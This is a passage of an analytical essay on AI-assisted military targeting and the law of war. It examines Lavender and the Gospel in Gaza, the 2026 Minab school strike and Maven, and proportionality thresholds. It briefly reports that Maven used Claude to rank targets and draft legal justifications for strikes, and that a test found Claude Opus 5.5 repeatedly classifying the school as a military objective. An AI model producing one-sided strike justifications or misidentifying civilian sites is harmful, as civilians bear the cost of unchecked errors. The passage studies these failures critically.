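A number cannot express the whole standard. Suppose two houses each have a 90 per cent chance of being a command post. A drone above the first could establish within ten minutes whether it is one, while no further information is available about the second. Attacking the first house without looking would breach the duty to verify, whatever the percentage. The second raises only the question of doubt. Because a house is normally a dwelling, a one-in-ten chance that it is only a family home is hard to dismiss as no doubt.

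An average can also mislead in an individual case. If 90 per cent of people with a certain score are fighters, but one man's file contains a recent pay slip from a hospital, 90 per cent is no longer the right estimate of the chance that he is a fighter. The figure may also be wrong for the whole group if the proportion of fighters in the population has changed since testing. A threshold can set a minimum that a system must meet before it is used, but an officer would still have to examine the particular person or building.

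### Why a profile is not the legal test

Members of a state's armed forces are generally lawful targets because of that membership. For organised armed groups such as Hamas's military wing, the ICRC limits membership to people with a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role that involves taking part in the fighting. The United States and Israel use broader concepts of membership. Civilians lose protection only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, this requires an act that is likely to cause military harm, injure protected people or damage protected objects. There must be a direct causal link between the act and that harm. The act must also have a "belligerent nexus", meaning that its purpose is to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another. That purpose must be evident from the act itself, whatever the person's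 state of mind.

A statistical profile measures how closely a person resembles people already on a list. Wolf separates legally determinative features, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, from proxy features, which merely tend to accompany them. Proxies are not unlawful in themselves. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the armed forces, so even a uniform is a proxy. But states design uniforms to show membership, and in a conventional war the link is close to perfect. Frequent changes of address are a weaker proxy for being a fighter, because they are not meant to signal membership and many civilians also move often during a war.

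Combining weak proxies can produce stronger evidence. In Wolf's example, ten features that each mean little could together indicate a 90 per cent chance that someone belongs to an armed group. Whether they do depends on the examples used in training. If engineers label police officers and rescue workers as members of the group, the software may become very good at finding people connected with the local government and give them high scores even if they don't belong to the group.

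Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that even software that never formally classifies a person in legal terms can influence how an officer does so. Her example is a system meant to detect threats from the way people move, which flags a disabled civilian whose gait or walking aid was missing from the training data. If the flag fits what the officer already expects, the officer will probably miss the mistake and take the unusual movement to mean that the person is hostile.

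### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

Israel's war in Gaza began after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. The most detailed accounts of Israel's use of AI in the war come from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call.

*‘A mass assassination factory’*, +972 Magazine's investigation into the Gospel, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They described the Gospel as software that processes very large amounts of data and recommends buildings to attack, including the homes of suspected junior fighters. One former officer said a person would look at each target before an attack but need not spend much time on it. Another, from the unit that prepares targets, said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

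Some of this has official support. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), said in a 2023 interview that an AI-based system had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where the army had at times produced 50 a year before then. By 10 November 2023, the IDF had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days. It has not said how many of these the Gospel recommended.

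Six intelligence officers told Abraham (2024, *‘Lavender’*) that the Lavender software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Four of them said that at one stage it had marked some 37,000 people. Before the war, analysts built a separate case against each human target, and the list contained a few dozen senior men. According to the officers, the army then decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target regardless of rank, but it had too few analysts to build that many cases by hand.

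About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. The officers said that 90 per cent proved correct, and that the army then approved general use of the list without requiring anyone to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. For junior suspects, the remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man, since the armed wings have no known women members. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day, with "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts.

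Checking a target's sex can remove some errors, but only those in which a woman was marked. If 10 of every 100 marked people were marked wrongly and 3 of those 10 were women, the check would leave 7 errors among 97 people. The officers said that no procedure existed to detect when a marked man was a civilian.

An error rate of 10 per cent across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked, but the true number could be well above or below that. If the sample had 300 people, for example, chance alone would give a plausible range of about 2,500 to 5,000. A larger uncertainty is what the staff checked. Abraham writes that they checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, and elsewhere that the other 10 per cent were not in its military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also ran ministries, police and rescue services. If the staff counted any affiliation as a correct result, more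 than 10 per cent of the people marked would not have been fighters.

The sources give some reason to suspect this. One source, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said its training examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. An officer said the army lowered its threshold for attack on days with too few targets, and that a broader definition of "operative" brought in police and civil defence staff. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) adds that American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 before the war. The list of 37,000 also included suspected members of Islamic Jihad, so the gap doesn't prove that the list was inflated. But if the army lowered its threshold because it was short of targets, the change had nothing to do with how much doubt there was about any individual.

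Where's Daddy? was one of several programs that tracked marked people and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. One source said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. The program seems to have relied on mobile phones, and an officer said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else.

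Tracking adds a chance of error that an attack on a visible soldier does not have. If 90 of 100 marked people are members, and the phone leads to the right person in 90% of cases, the software correctly locates a member in 81 cases. Abraham also reports that bombs sometimes hit a home when the target was not there, because officers had not checked in real time whether the target was inside.

### What Israel says, and what is confirmed

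The IDF (2024) rejects this account in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026. It says that the Gospel suggests objects that an analyst might research, and that Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence. It also says that neither may be the sole basis for identifying a target. A trained analyst must examine the sources independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and an operational commander decides on the strike after a separate assessment of each attack. The IDF told the Washington Post, in a statement carried by the NZ Herald, that the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate.

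The Guardian saw the six officers' testimony before publication, but its report does not independently confirm their account because it relies on the same people. Fortune (2024) noted that the officers were unnamed and that it could not verify what they said. Other evidence supports some of their claims better than others.

| Claim | Public evidence | IDF position |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel helps to produce building targets | Official statements, as well as anonymous sources | Confirms the tool but says that it only makes suggestions |
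| Lavender holds data on suspected members of armed groups | Official statements | Confirms it and calls it a database |
| Lavender scores people by likely membership | Anonymous officers, a 2023 military lecture and three people who spoke to the Washington Post | Denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist |
| 37,000 people marked, 10 per cent errors, checks of 20 seconds | Anonymous officers | Denies having a kill list and says that analysts examine each target |
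| A program alerts staff when a tracked person reaches a place | Anonymous officers; Human Rights Watch confirmed a tool with this function | Doesn't mention it in its account of the tools |

The lecture is the strongest evidence against the denial about scoring. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people take the final decisions. Human Rights Watch (2024) concludes in a question-and-answer paper on digital tools in Gaza that the software was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the Washington Post's report, lists factors that could raise a person's score, including membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant and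 frequent changes of address or phone number.

The lecture also described the training method, positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give the software a set of known militants and a much larger set of people whose status is unknown. The larger set contains both civilians and undiscovered militants, so when the software picks someone out of it, the training data can't show whether it has found a militant or made an error. Finding out requires an investigation, so the manual sample was the main evidence of Lavender's accuracy.

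The IDF's own descriptions of these tools have also changed. Its spokesperson said on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and Kochavi had said that the 2021 machine turned data into targets for attack. In its later account, the IDF says that the tools do not generate targets on their own. The statements are compatible if "targets" in 2023 meant candidates for an analyst to examine. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

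In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF said that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. The officers say that practice was different in the first weeks of the war. The logs could settle the question, since they would show how long analysts spent on each target and which files they opened. Directives and anonymous testimony cannot. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a defence think tank in London, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, though in its view the evidence points to a greater concern with speed than with accuracy. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the army used the tools, or how it combined them with other intelligence.

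If the officers' account is right, the legal problem is serious even with a system that is correct 90 per cent of the time, because nobody had to check the raw intelligence, although it was available. The army would also have known that about one name in ten was wrong and had no procedure for identifying the errors. If the IDF's account is right, the same software could have supported lawful attacks, because an analyst would have established each target's status from other evidence.

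### Does AI raise the duty to verify?

Supporters of a stricter duty base their argument on the word "feasible" in Article 57. A check that took a week in 1977 might take minutes with software that searches old drone footage, maps and public records. If a force owns such software and has time to run it, they argue, the check is practically possible, so Article 57 requires it. The tribunal committee's reference to available technical means supports this reading.

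This could be said to penalise forces for buying better equipment and to hold the two sides in a war to different standards, but the law already accepts that result. A force with a drone over a village can see more than a force without one and has to use what it can see, though the Protocol does not oblige any force to buy a drone.

A stronger reply is that AI can make verification harder by increasing the number of targets that need it. Suppose a team of 20 analysts, each working eight hours a day, receives 10 candidate targets a day. The team can spend 16 hours on each. If software raises the number of candidates to 200, the time for each falls to 48 minutes, and the checks will be as good as before only if the software also saves a great deal of work on every file. A commander might then say that no more than 48 minutes per target is feasible.

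But the force itself chose to pursue all 200, and the analysts could examine the 10 most important ones as carefully as before. The exception is a real emergency, such as a rocket launcher preparing to fire, when people would die if the force waited. Outside emergencies, the argument for a higher duty applies to any error the force could find with little effort using a tool it already has. It does not mean that every new sensor or model raises the standard for all attacks.

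### Can a recommendation count as verification?

An analyst who confirms a proposal by reading the software's own summary of the underlying records has not verified it, because a copied source repeats the original's errors. On this view, a recommendation can start an inquiry but never complete one. The IDF's stated rule that neither tool may be the sole basis for a target reflects much the same principle.

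The best objection is that Article 57 prescribes a result, not a method, and doesn't say that the verifier must be human. People are also not always the more reliable check. Wolf sees no inherent reason why an AI-supported method must produce more false positives than one without AI. One of Abraham's sources said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A second program that compares the address with a current list of clinics adds more to verification than a person's 20-second check of the target's sex.

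Software can sometimes provide verification, because one system's output can test another's if their errors are independent. This does not show that a recommendation can verify itself, however accurate the system has been. A 90 per cent accuracy record is a reason to take a recommendation seriously, but it adds no information about the particular house beyond what the software has already used.

The hard case is one where no other check is possible. When a radar detects an incoming missile seconds before impact, the crew can only trust it or do nothing. If they fire, they comply with Article 57, because no further check is feasible. That reasoning doesn't apply to a man asleep at home, whom the force can watch for another day. Another officer defended Lavender by saying that junior militants were not worth an analyst's time. But an analyst's check protects a person who may have been wrongly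 marked, and whose life is worth the same whatever rank the software suggested.

### What a real verification step contains

The reviewer needs at least one source that did not contribute to the recommendation. According to Wolf, a human can catch an error either by looking again at the data the software used and asking whether the result seems plausible, or by applying a feature the software has not considered. New information is usually the better check, because nobody can retrace a whole calculation involving hundreds of features in the little time available. The new information also has to bear on the legal question. It could be, for example, evidence of what a suspected fighter does in the group, or recent observation of who goes into a house and what they carry.

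Each item also needs the date of the underlying observation, which may be years earlier than the date it entered the database. Since the observation, a man may have left an armed group or a phone may have changed hands. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake in the code of its evacuation website. The population figures matched a census about ten years old, although most of Gaza's people had been displaced by then. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the file, but anyone relying on such figures to judge whether a district was empty could be badly wrong.

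Analysts who look only for signs of military activity will tend to find them, so somebody has to look for signs of civilian use as well. For a building, they need to ask who sleeps there, whether it houses a school or clinic, and whether displaced families have moved in. For a person, they need to check whether each suspicious feature has an innocent explanation, such as a police job, a relative in Hamas or a second-hand phone. If the search finds nothing because the force has no coverage of the area, the analysts should record that in the file, since a lack of information is not evidence that civilians are absent.

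Finally, the reviewer must be able to stop the attack. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be called off if the target turns out to be civilian, and this duty continues after approval. The person watching the house therefore needs a direct line to the crew, and the crew needs orders that let them turn back. Because doubt counts in favour of civilian status, an unsure reviewer should be able to reject a target without proving that the target is a civilian. The officer proposing the strike has to resolve the doubt, and if the officer cannot do so before the aircraft arrives, the crew must not attack.

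## When the target record is out of date: the Minab school strike

At about 10:45 am on Saturday 28 February 2026, American missiles began hitting a naval base in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The base belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. Saturday starts the Iranian working week, and classes were in session at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, which stood beside the base on land that had once been part of it. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school's building and grounds. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls this the deadliest reported strike of the war.

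The missiles seem to have hit where they were aimed. Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures inside the base. Experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The planners were therefore wrong about what the building was. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry traced this mistake to outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which officers at US Central Command had used to create the coordinates, The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March.

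A full inquiry began the same month, but the Pentagon has not published it. The most detailed account comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg for a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. They described small decisions and missed opportunities that accumulated. At each step, one can ask whether better software, better data or more human time would probably have saved the school.

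### How many people died

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, put the total at 156. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, breaks this down into 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which adds up to 155. Amnesty also gives 156. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a minimum of 156 from the investigative outlet Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and first responders. Shalev also cites independent investigators who counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

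The higher figures come from Iranian officials and state media, and part of the difference seems to come from confusion over whether 168 counts only the children or everyone killed. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives CNN's total of 182, which matches state media reports of 168 children and 14 teachers. The Associated Press reported 168 deaths in total, most of them children. In November, Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), citing Iranian state television, also gave a total of 168, including 123 children. If 168 is the total, 182 counts the teachers twice.

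In the first two weeks, Iranian authorities gave the New York Times another figure, at least 175. Human Rights Watch (2026) checked lists from that period with dozens of names and matched some of the names to body bags and caskets. There is still no final count. The best-supported total is about 156, including 120 or slightly more children, although several of the counts that agree on it may draw on the prosecutor's count.

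### A record that nobody corrected

The DIA maintains a database of possible targets, each with a "basic encyclopedia" number. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* explains that military agencies and commands are responsible for keeping the intelligence behind each number current. The database listed the Minab site as an IRGC facility, which was probably accurate when analysts wrote the entry. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base form one compound.

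SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that by 2016, the year the school opened, images showed a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance. The dividing walls and entrances appear to have been complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch and play markings on the ground, but the site kept its old classification.

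These images were on commercial sale, so collecting more data would have added little. Somebody had to compare them with the record. Software that compares old and new images of every listed site could have detected the new wall, and an analyst could have found it with an hour's work at any time in the nine years before the strike.

One analyst noticed changes to the site and logged remarks about them as early as 2019, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database that feeds targeting. The US government therefore already held the information it needed, but nobody building a strike list would have come across it, even with more time. This is where better software could have helped most, with or without AI. A link between the two systems would have put the analyst's note beside the target record, though someone would still have had to read the note and change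 the classification.

The Pentagon's targeting systems did carry more general warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review, CNN reported in July. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of CNN's report, much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. That order makes sense for finding targets that move, but less sense for protecting civilians, because a building's occupants can change.

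Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school, according to a CNN report carried by the Californian television station KEYT. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. If that is right, the warning software worked, but the process lacked time for people to check the flagged records, or a rule that kept those records off the target list until someone attached a recent image.

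Such a rule might not have taken much staff time. If, hypothetically, 300 of the opening targets had carried warnings and rechecking each one took ten minutes, the work would have taken 50 hours, or about a day for six analysts.

### Entry into Maven and the Day 1 list

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets on its first day. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site, still under its old classification, into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets. It was among the targets recommended for the first day.

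In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, which included assessing how well each one fitted the aims of the operation. People involved in the inquiry said that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. The slower process would have been safer only if someone had looked at a recent image of the site. An IRGC naval facility fitted the aims of this operation very well, so someone who spent hours comparing the same record with the same aims would have recommended it too. The officials' accounts don't establish how often staff used to check recent images.

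Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain why. Better software might have met that expectation, but an on-screen notice that nobody had checked the record's age could have corrected the expectation at almost no cost.

### The reviews that missed the school

After Maven produced its recommendations, the site went through the remaining stages of review. In US doctrine, the whole process traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. It isn't public which of them examined the Minab file or for how long. A lawyer who read only that file would have had an easy case to judge, because it described the target as a naval facility.

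With a recent image, any of these people would have had a good chance of stopping the strike. The UN experts listed exterior murals, school signs and playground areas, all publicly visible before the attack. They also cited public reporting that a satellite image appeared to show children gathered in the courtyard. At this step, a few minutes spent looking at the site rather than its description would probably have changed the result.

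In a 2019 law, Congress ordered the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, and the Biden administration built up specialist teams for this work after the Kabul drone strike of 2021. The teams work with commanders on target planning, check that targets are military and help to compile no-strike lists, according to Michigan Public (2026). About 200 people once worked on this mission, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut that number by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign.

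Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials involved in the inquiry blamed the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. The team would have mapped the civilian surroundings, assessed who was present and developed less dangerous ways to attack.

The officials were unsure whether this would have been enough to raise questions about the site. Even the original ten people would have faced about 100 opening targets each. But they would have started from the civilian surroundings instead of the target record, so they would have been less likely to repeat its error. Their slower work in peacetime might have mattered more. If the no-strike list had included the school, planners could have caught the conflict with the target record even with little time in February.

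### Database failure, reliance on AI or haste

A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information in Maven. In March, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, former officials told O'Connor (2026) that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

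The best-documented facts support this view. The record had been wrong for years before the war, and NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had already shown that planners can misidentify a building without AI. But the error did no harm until someone relied on the record, so it can't explain why nobody checked the record in February.

Officials from the inquiry partly blamed staff who relied too much on the AI in Maven. This is plausible, and the two people who knew the contracts said that military users' ideas about a tool often differ from its contractual terms. But this explanation has the thinnest public evidence, because it rests on anonymous descriptions of what "some" personnel expected. Nobody has said whether those people handled the Minab target.

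It is also unclear how this explanation fits with CNN's report. If the databases already flagged old records, staff did not need Maven to identify them. Perhaps the warnings were lost when the records entered Maven, so the people using it never saw them. That would be a flaw in how the systems were connected, and better software would have fixed it. If the warnings were visible throughout, commanders knowingly took the risk, and another warning might not have changed their decision.

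The evidence for haste is stronger. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that the order for a massive first day of strikes had cut the time for finalising targets, and two of CNN's sources independently said the warnings were bypassed for expediency. The United States chose the date of its own attack, so the shortage of time was largely its own doing. Commanders could reply that surprise mattered, since the strikes of the first 24 hours also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who might have moved if they had been delayed. That would be a reason to strike him quickly, but the building in Minab would still have been there the next day.

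Haste and reliance on AI are hard to separate, because Maven helped make a first day of 1,000 targets possible. With a slower system, planners would have had to choose fewer targets, and a fixed site in a provincial town might have been left for a later, better-checked list. It might also have stayed on the first day's list, because the IRGC's navy was a priority. On the public evidence, the error came from the old record, and the last clear chance to prevent the deaths was lost with the decision to go ahead without updating it. That evidence does not prove that the deaths would have been avoided without Maven.

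Palantir has since changed Maven. According to a person familiar with the matter, the software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies but did not say how many. Palantir built these tools within months, which suggests that the Pentagon could have had them earlier if it had asked. They would have had a good chance of saving the school if they could search the 2019 note or recent images. If they could search only the main database, they would have found the same wrong entry, perhaps with a warning about its age.

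The role of Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir had added to Maven in late 2024, is unknown. In April, a group of Democratic senators asked Hegseth whether officials had used AI in developing the target. Even a yes would not show whether Claude had made an error. If someone asked Claude to summarise the site's record, an accurate summary would have repeated the old classification. If Claude had been given the 2019 note or a recent image and still recommended the site, it would have made a serious error of its own. The November test in which Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly selected the school as a military objective doesn't show whether either of these happened, because the researchers used a later, public model.

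### What the UN mission found

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran is a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022. Its September 2026 report (A/HRC/63/61) covers the American strikes and Iran's crackdown on protesters. The mission found that the crackdown involved crimes against humanity. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* says the experts interviewed 73 people inside and outside Iran and studied satellite images, photographs and video. They applied the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the proof a criminal court requires, and their findings are not legally binding.

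The UN mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. It also found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The officials who described an old target record did not mention this intelligence, but both accounts could be true, because planners may have had a recent report about the commander and an old description of the buildings. Such a report would have been a reason to check the site that day, even if it also made the strike more urgent.

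The mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" its target. It found that the failure to update the databases and confirm the building's status went beyond negligence. Although the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, the mission considered the attack indiscriminate, and therefore a war crime, because the attackers had not established that the building was a lawful target before they fired.

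The mission's most far-reaching finding was that the Americans acted recklessly while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The US government did not help the experts and, according to Shalev, left three letters unanswered, so they had to infer this awareness from outside evidence. CNN's report is the best public support for the inference. Commanders who know that a record is years old know that the building's use may have changed, even if nobody has mentioned a school. The inference would be weaker if the warnings were so common that commanders could learn little from them about any one target, or if the people who approved this strike never saw them. The finding does not settle whether any individual could be convicted.

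The mission reached a similar conclusion about a second American strike on the same day, which killed 22 people at a sports complex and nearby homes in the town of Lamerd. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission called on both countries to compensate victims in full.

The White House dismissed the report and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither response addressed the evidence about the school's walls, signs and playground. Iran has its own duties, and Amnesty urged it to move civilians away from military sites where feasible. The school's position beside a base put the children at greater risk, but it did not make the school a lawful target.

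### The unpublished inquiry

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. In June he said that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school, and in July he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened. Officials close to the inquiry say it has been nearly complete for several months. In October, sources told Bloomberg that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold its report until at least after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections were on 3 November, and the Pentagon had not released the report by late that month.

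More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth on 8 October about civilian casualties in Iran. On 22 November, Sputnik reported that Iran had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries over the strike, with some lawsuits filed and others still being registered. Iran is also considering approaching the International Criminal Court.

The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report on the strike to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks the report's release. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days start only when the inquiry is complete, and the Pentagon still describes it as ongoing.

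## Planning support and the weighing of civilian harm

If planners estimated civilian casualties for the building in Minab, the outdated file would have given them no reason to count children. Any mistake about what the target is carries over into the casualty estimate. Even when the file is right and the target is lawful, someone has to decide how to strike it and whether the harm to civilians nearby rules out the strike. Planning software now contributes to both decisions.

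### What planning tools produce

An armed group might store rockets in a garage beside a bakery. Once analysts have verified that the garage is a military objective, a planning tool can rank it against other targets, suggest a weapon, draw the blast radius and estimate how many civilians would die. It can also draft several courses of action, or alternative plans for achieving the same goal.

Military Times reports that Maven recommends weapons and generates strike packages, the combinations of aircraft, weapons and support for an attack. According to the same report, Maven has used Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. The Pentagon is developing another planning tool, Thunderforge, with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes plans for Thunderforge to draft operation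 orders and compare courses of action in automated wargames, initially for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

Militaries were estimating casualties before these systems existed. American planners have long used software, including a program nicknamed "Bugsplat", to estimate harm based on imagery and weapon data. They also have tables showing how many people are likely to be in an area. Machine learning could refine such estimates, for example by using a week of drone video to count the people who visit a bakery.

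Using AI to draft legal justifications for strikes is newer and more worrying. A lawyer who starts from a finished justification has to find the flaw in a text written to support the strike, rather than work out what the evidence supports. It isn't public how military lawyers use Maven's drafts, or whether they read the underlying evidence first. The drafts would be more useful if the software also wrote the best case against each strike and linked both arguments to their sources.

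### What the officer never sees

In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*. That is about 300 solutions per problem, too many for anyone to compare during an operation, so a tool used in practice has to rank them and display only a few.

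For the garage, the full set might include these four plans.

| Plan (illustrative) | Time until strike | Chance of destroying the rockets | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb, by day | 20 minutes | 95% | 4 |
| Large bomb from another direction, by day | 30 minutes | 95% | 3.5 |
| Two small bombs, by day | 40 minutes | 90% | 2 |
| Two small bombs, after the bakery closes | 9 hours | 90% | 0.2 |

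If the tool ranks plans by speed and shows only the top three, a careful officer will choose the two small bombs by day and believe it is the safest plan, because the night strike, with a tenth of the expected deaths, is not shown. The officer makes a real choice using correct numbers, but whoever set the ranking has already removed the best option.

This matters legally because Article 57(2)(a)(ii) of Additional Protocol I requires feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack. Waiting nine hours might not be feasible if the group is about to fire the rockets, but it probably is if the rockets are only in storage. The officer can't judge whether a plan is feasible if the software has discarded it. A simple safeguard would be to always display the plan with the lowest expected harm, along with the reason for its rank.

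### What the proportionality rule requires

An attack may still harm civilians after precautions are taken, and the proportionality rule limits how much harm an attacker may accept. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects or a combination of these, if the harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Under Article 57(2)(a)(iii), those who plan or decide on an attack must refrain from launching one that would break this rule. The duty to call off an attack also applies if it becomes apparent only later that the attack would break the rule.

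As with the duty to verify, the test is what the attacker could foresee, so the number of people a strike kills, whether none or ten, does not by itself determine whether it was lawful.

Some of the assessment is factual, such as how many people are usually in the bakery at noon, how far the blast will carry, and how likely the bomb is to destroy the rockets. Software can estimate these things, and investigators can later compare at least some of the estimates with what happened. An estimate that counts only deaths is incomplete, because the rule also covers injuries, such as the loss of a limb, and damage to the bakery.

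Military advantage is partly factual too. Analysts can estimate how many rockets a strike would destroy, but how much that matters depends on what the group could do with the rockets and what the commander is trying to achieve.

Whether the harm is excessive is a different kind of judgement, because lives and rockets have no common unit. No measurement after the strike could show that four deaths were too many for 30 rockets. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing acknowledged that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh civilian harm against military advantage differently. It proposed using the standard of the reasonable commander, which courts also apply to verification.

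Engineers could train a model on thousands of past decisions to predict whether commanders would approve a strike. Even if its predictions were very accurate, they would reflect only what commanders have done. If commanders had been too permissive, the model would reproduce their permissiveness in results that appear neutral.

### An estimate of 4 and a cut-off of 5

The estimate of 4 deaths for the large bomb is an average. Possible deaths range from 0 to 15, depending mostly on the queue outside the bakery. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that nobody dies, a 30 per cent chance of 3 deaths, a 20 per cent chance of 8 and a 10 per cent chance of 15. The average is 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.

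Now suppose the force's rules let a local commander approve any strike with an estimate below 5. The commander could approve the garage strike, although it has a 30 per cent chance of killing at least 8 people. A strike elsewhere with an estimate of 6 and a range of 5 to 7 would go to a higher headquarters, even though its worst outcome is less than half as bad.

The range also gives an officer a reason to ask for drone video, which the average of 4 alone does not. The range is wide because nobody has checked the queue, and a few minutes of video could show whether anyone is there. If the street is empty, the expected harm is close to zero, but if 20 people are waiting, the crew should hold off.

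The cut-off also leaves out military advantage, so a commander who relies on it alone has not made the full comparison the law requires. Four deaths might well be excessive if the garage contains one broken launcher, yet the strike would pass. Six might not be excessive if the group is about to fire 30 rockets at a crowded town, but the rule would hold that strike back.

A sensible use of cut-offs is to decide who must approve a strike. Drinkall cites research by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal that puts the American threshold at 30 expected civilian deaths during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and reportedly at 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Strikes above the threshold needed approval from as high as the defence secretary or the president. Senior officials therefore had to review some of the most harmful proposals, but a strike wasn't lawful simply because it fell below the threshold.

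In practice, though, planners can easily come to treat a threshold as an allowance, as reportedly happened in Gaza, where Abraham's sources described limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. A threshold also gives planners an incentive to adjust their assumptions. If an estimate of 5.2 means hours of delay and 4.9 means immediate approval, somebody will be tempted to assume a slightly shorter queue. The Pentagon had dropped such casualty cut-offs from its doctrine by 2018.

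### How 100 small risks become 50 deaths

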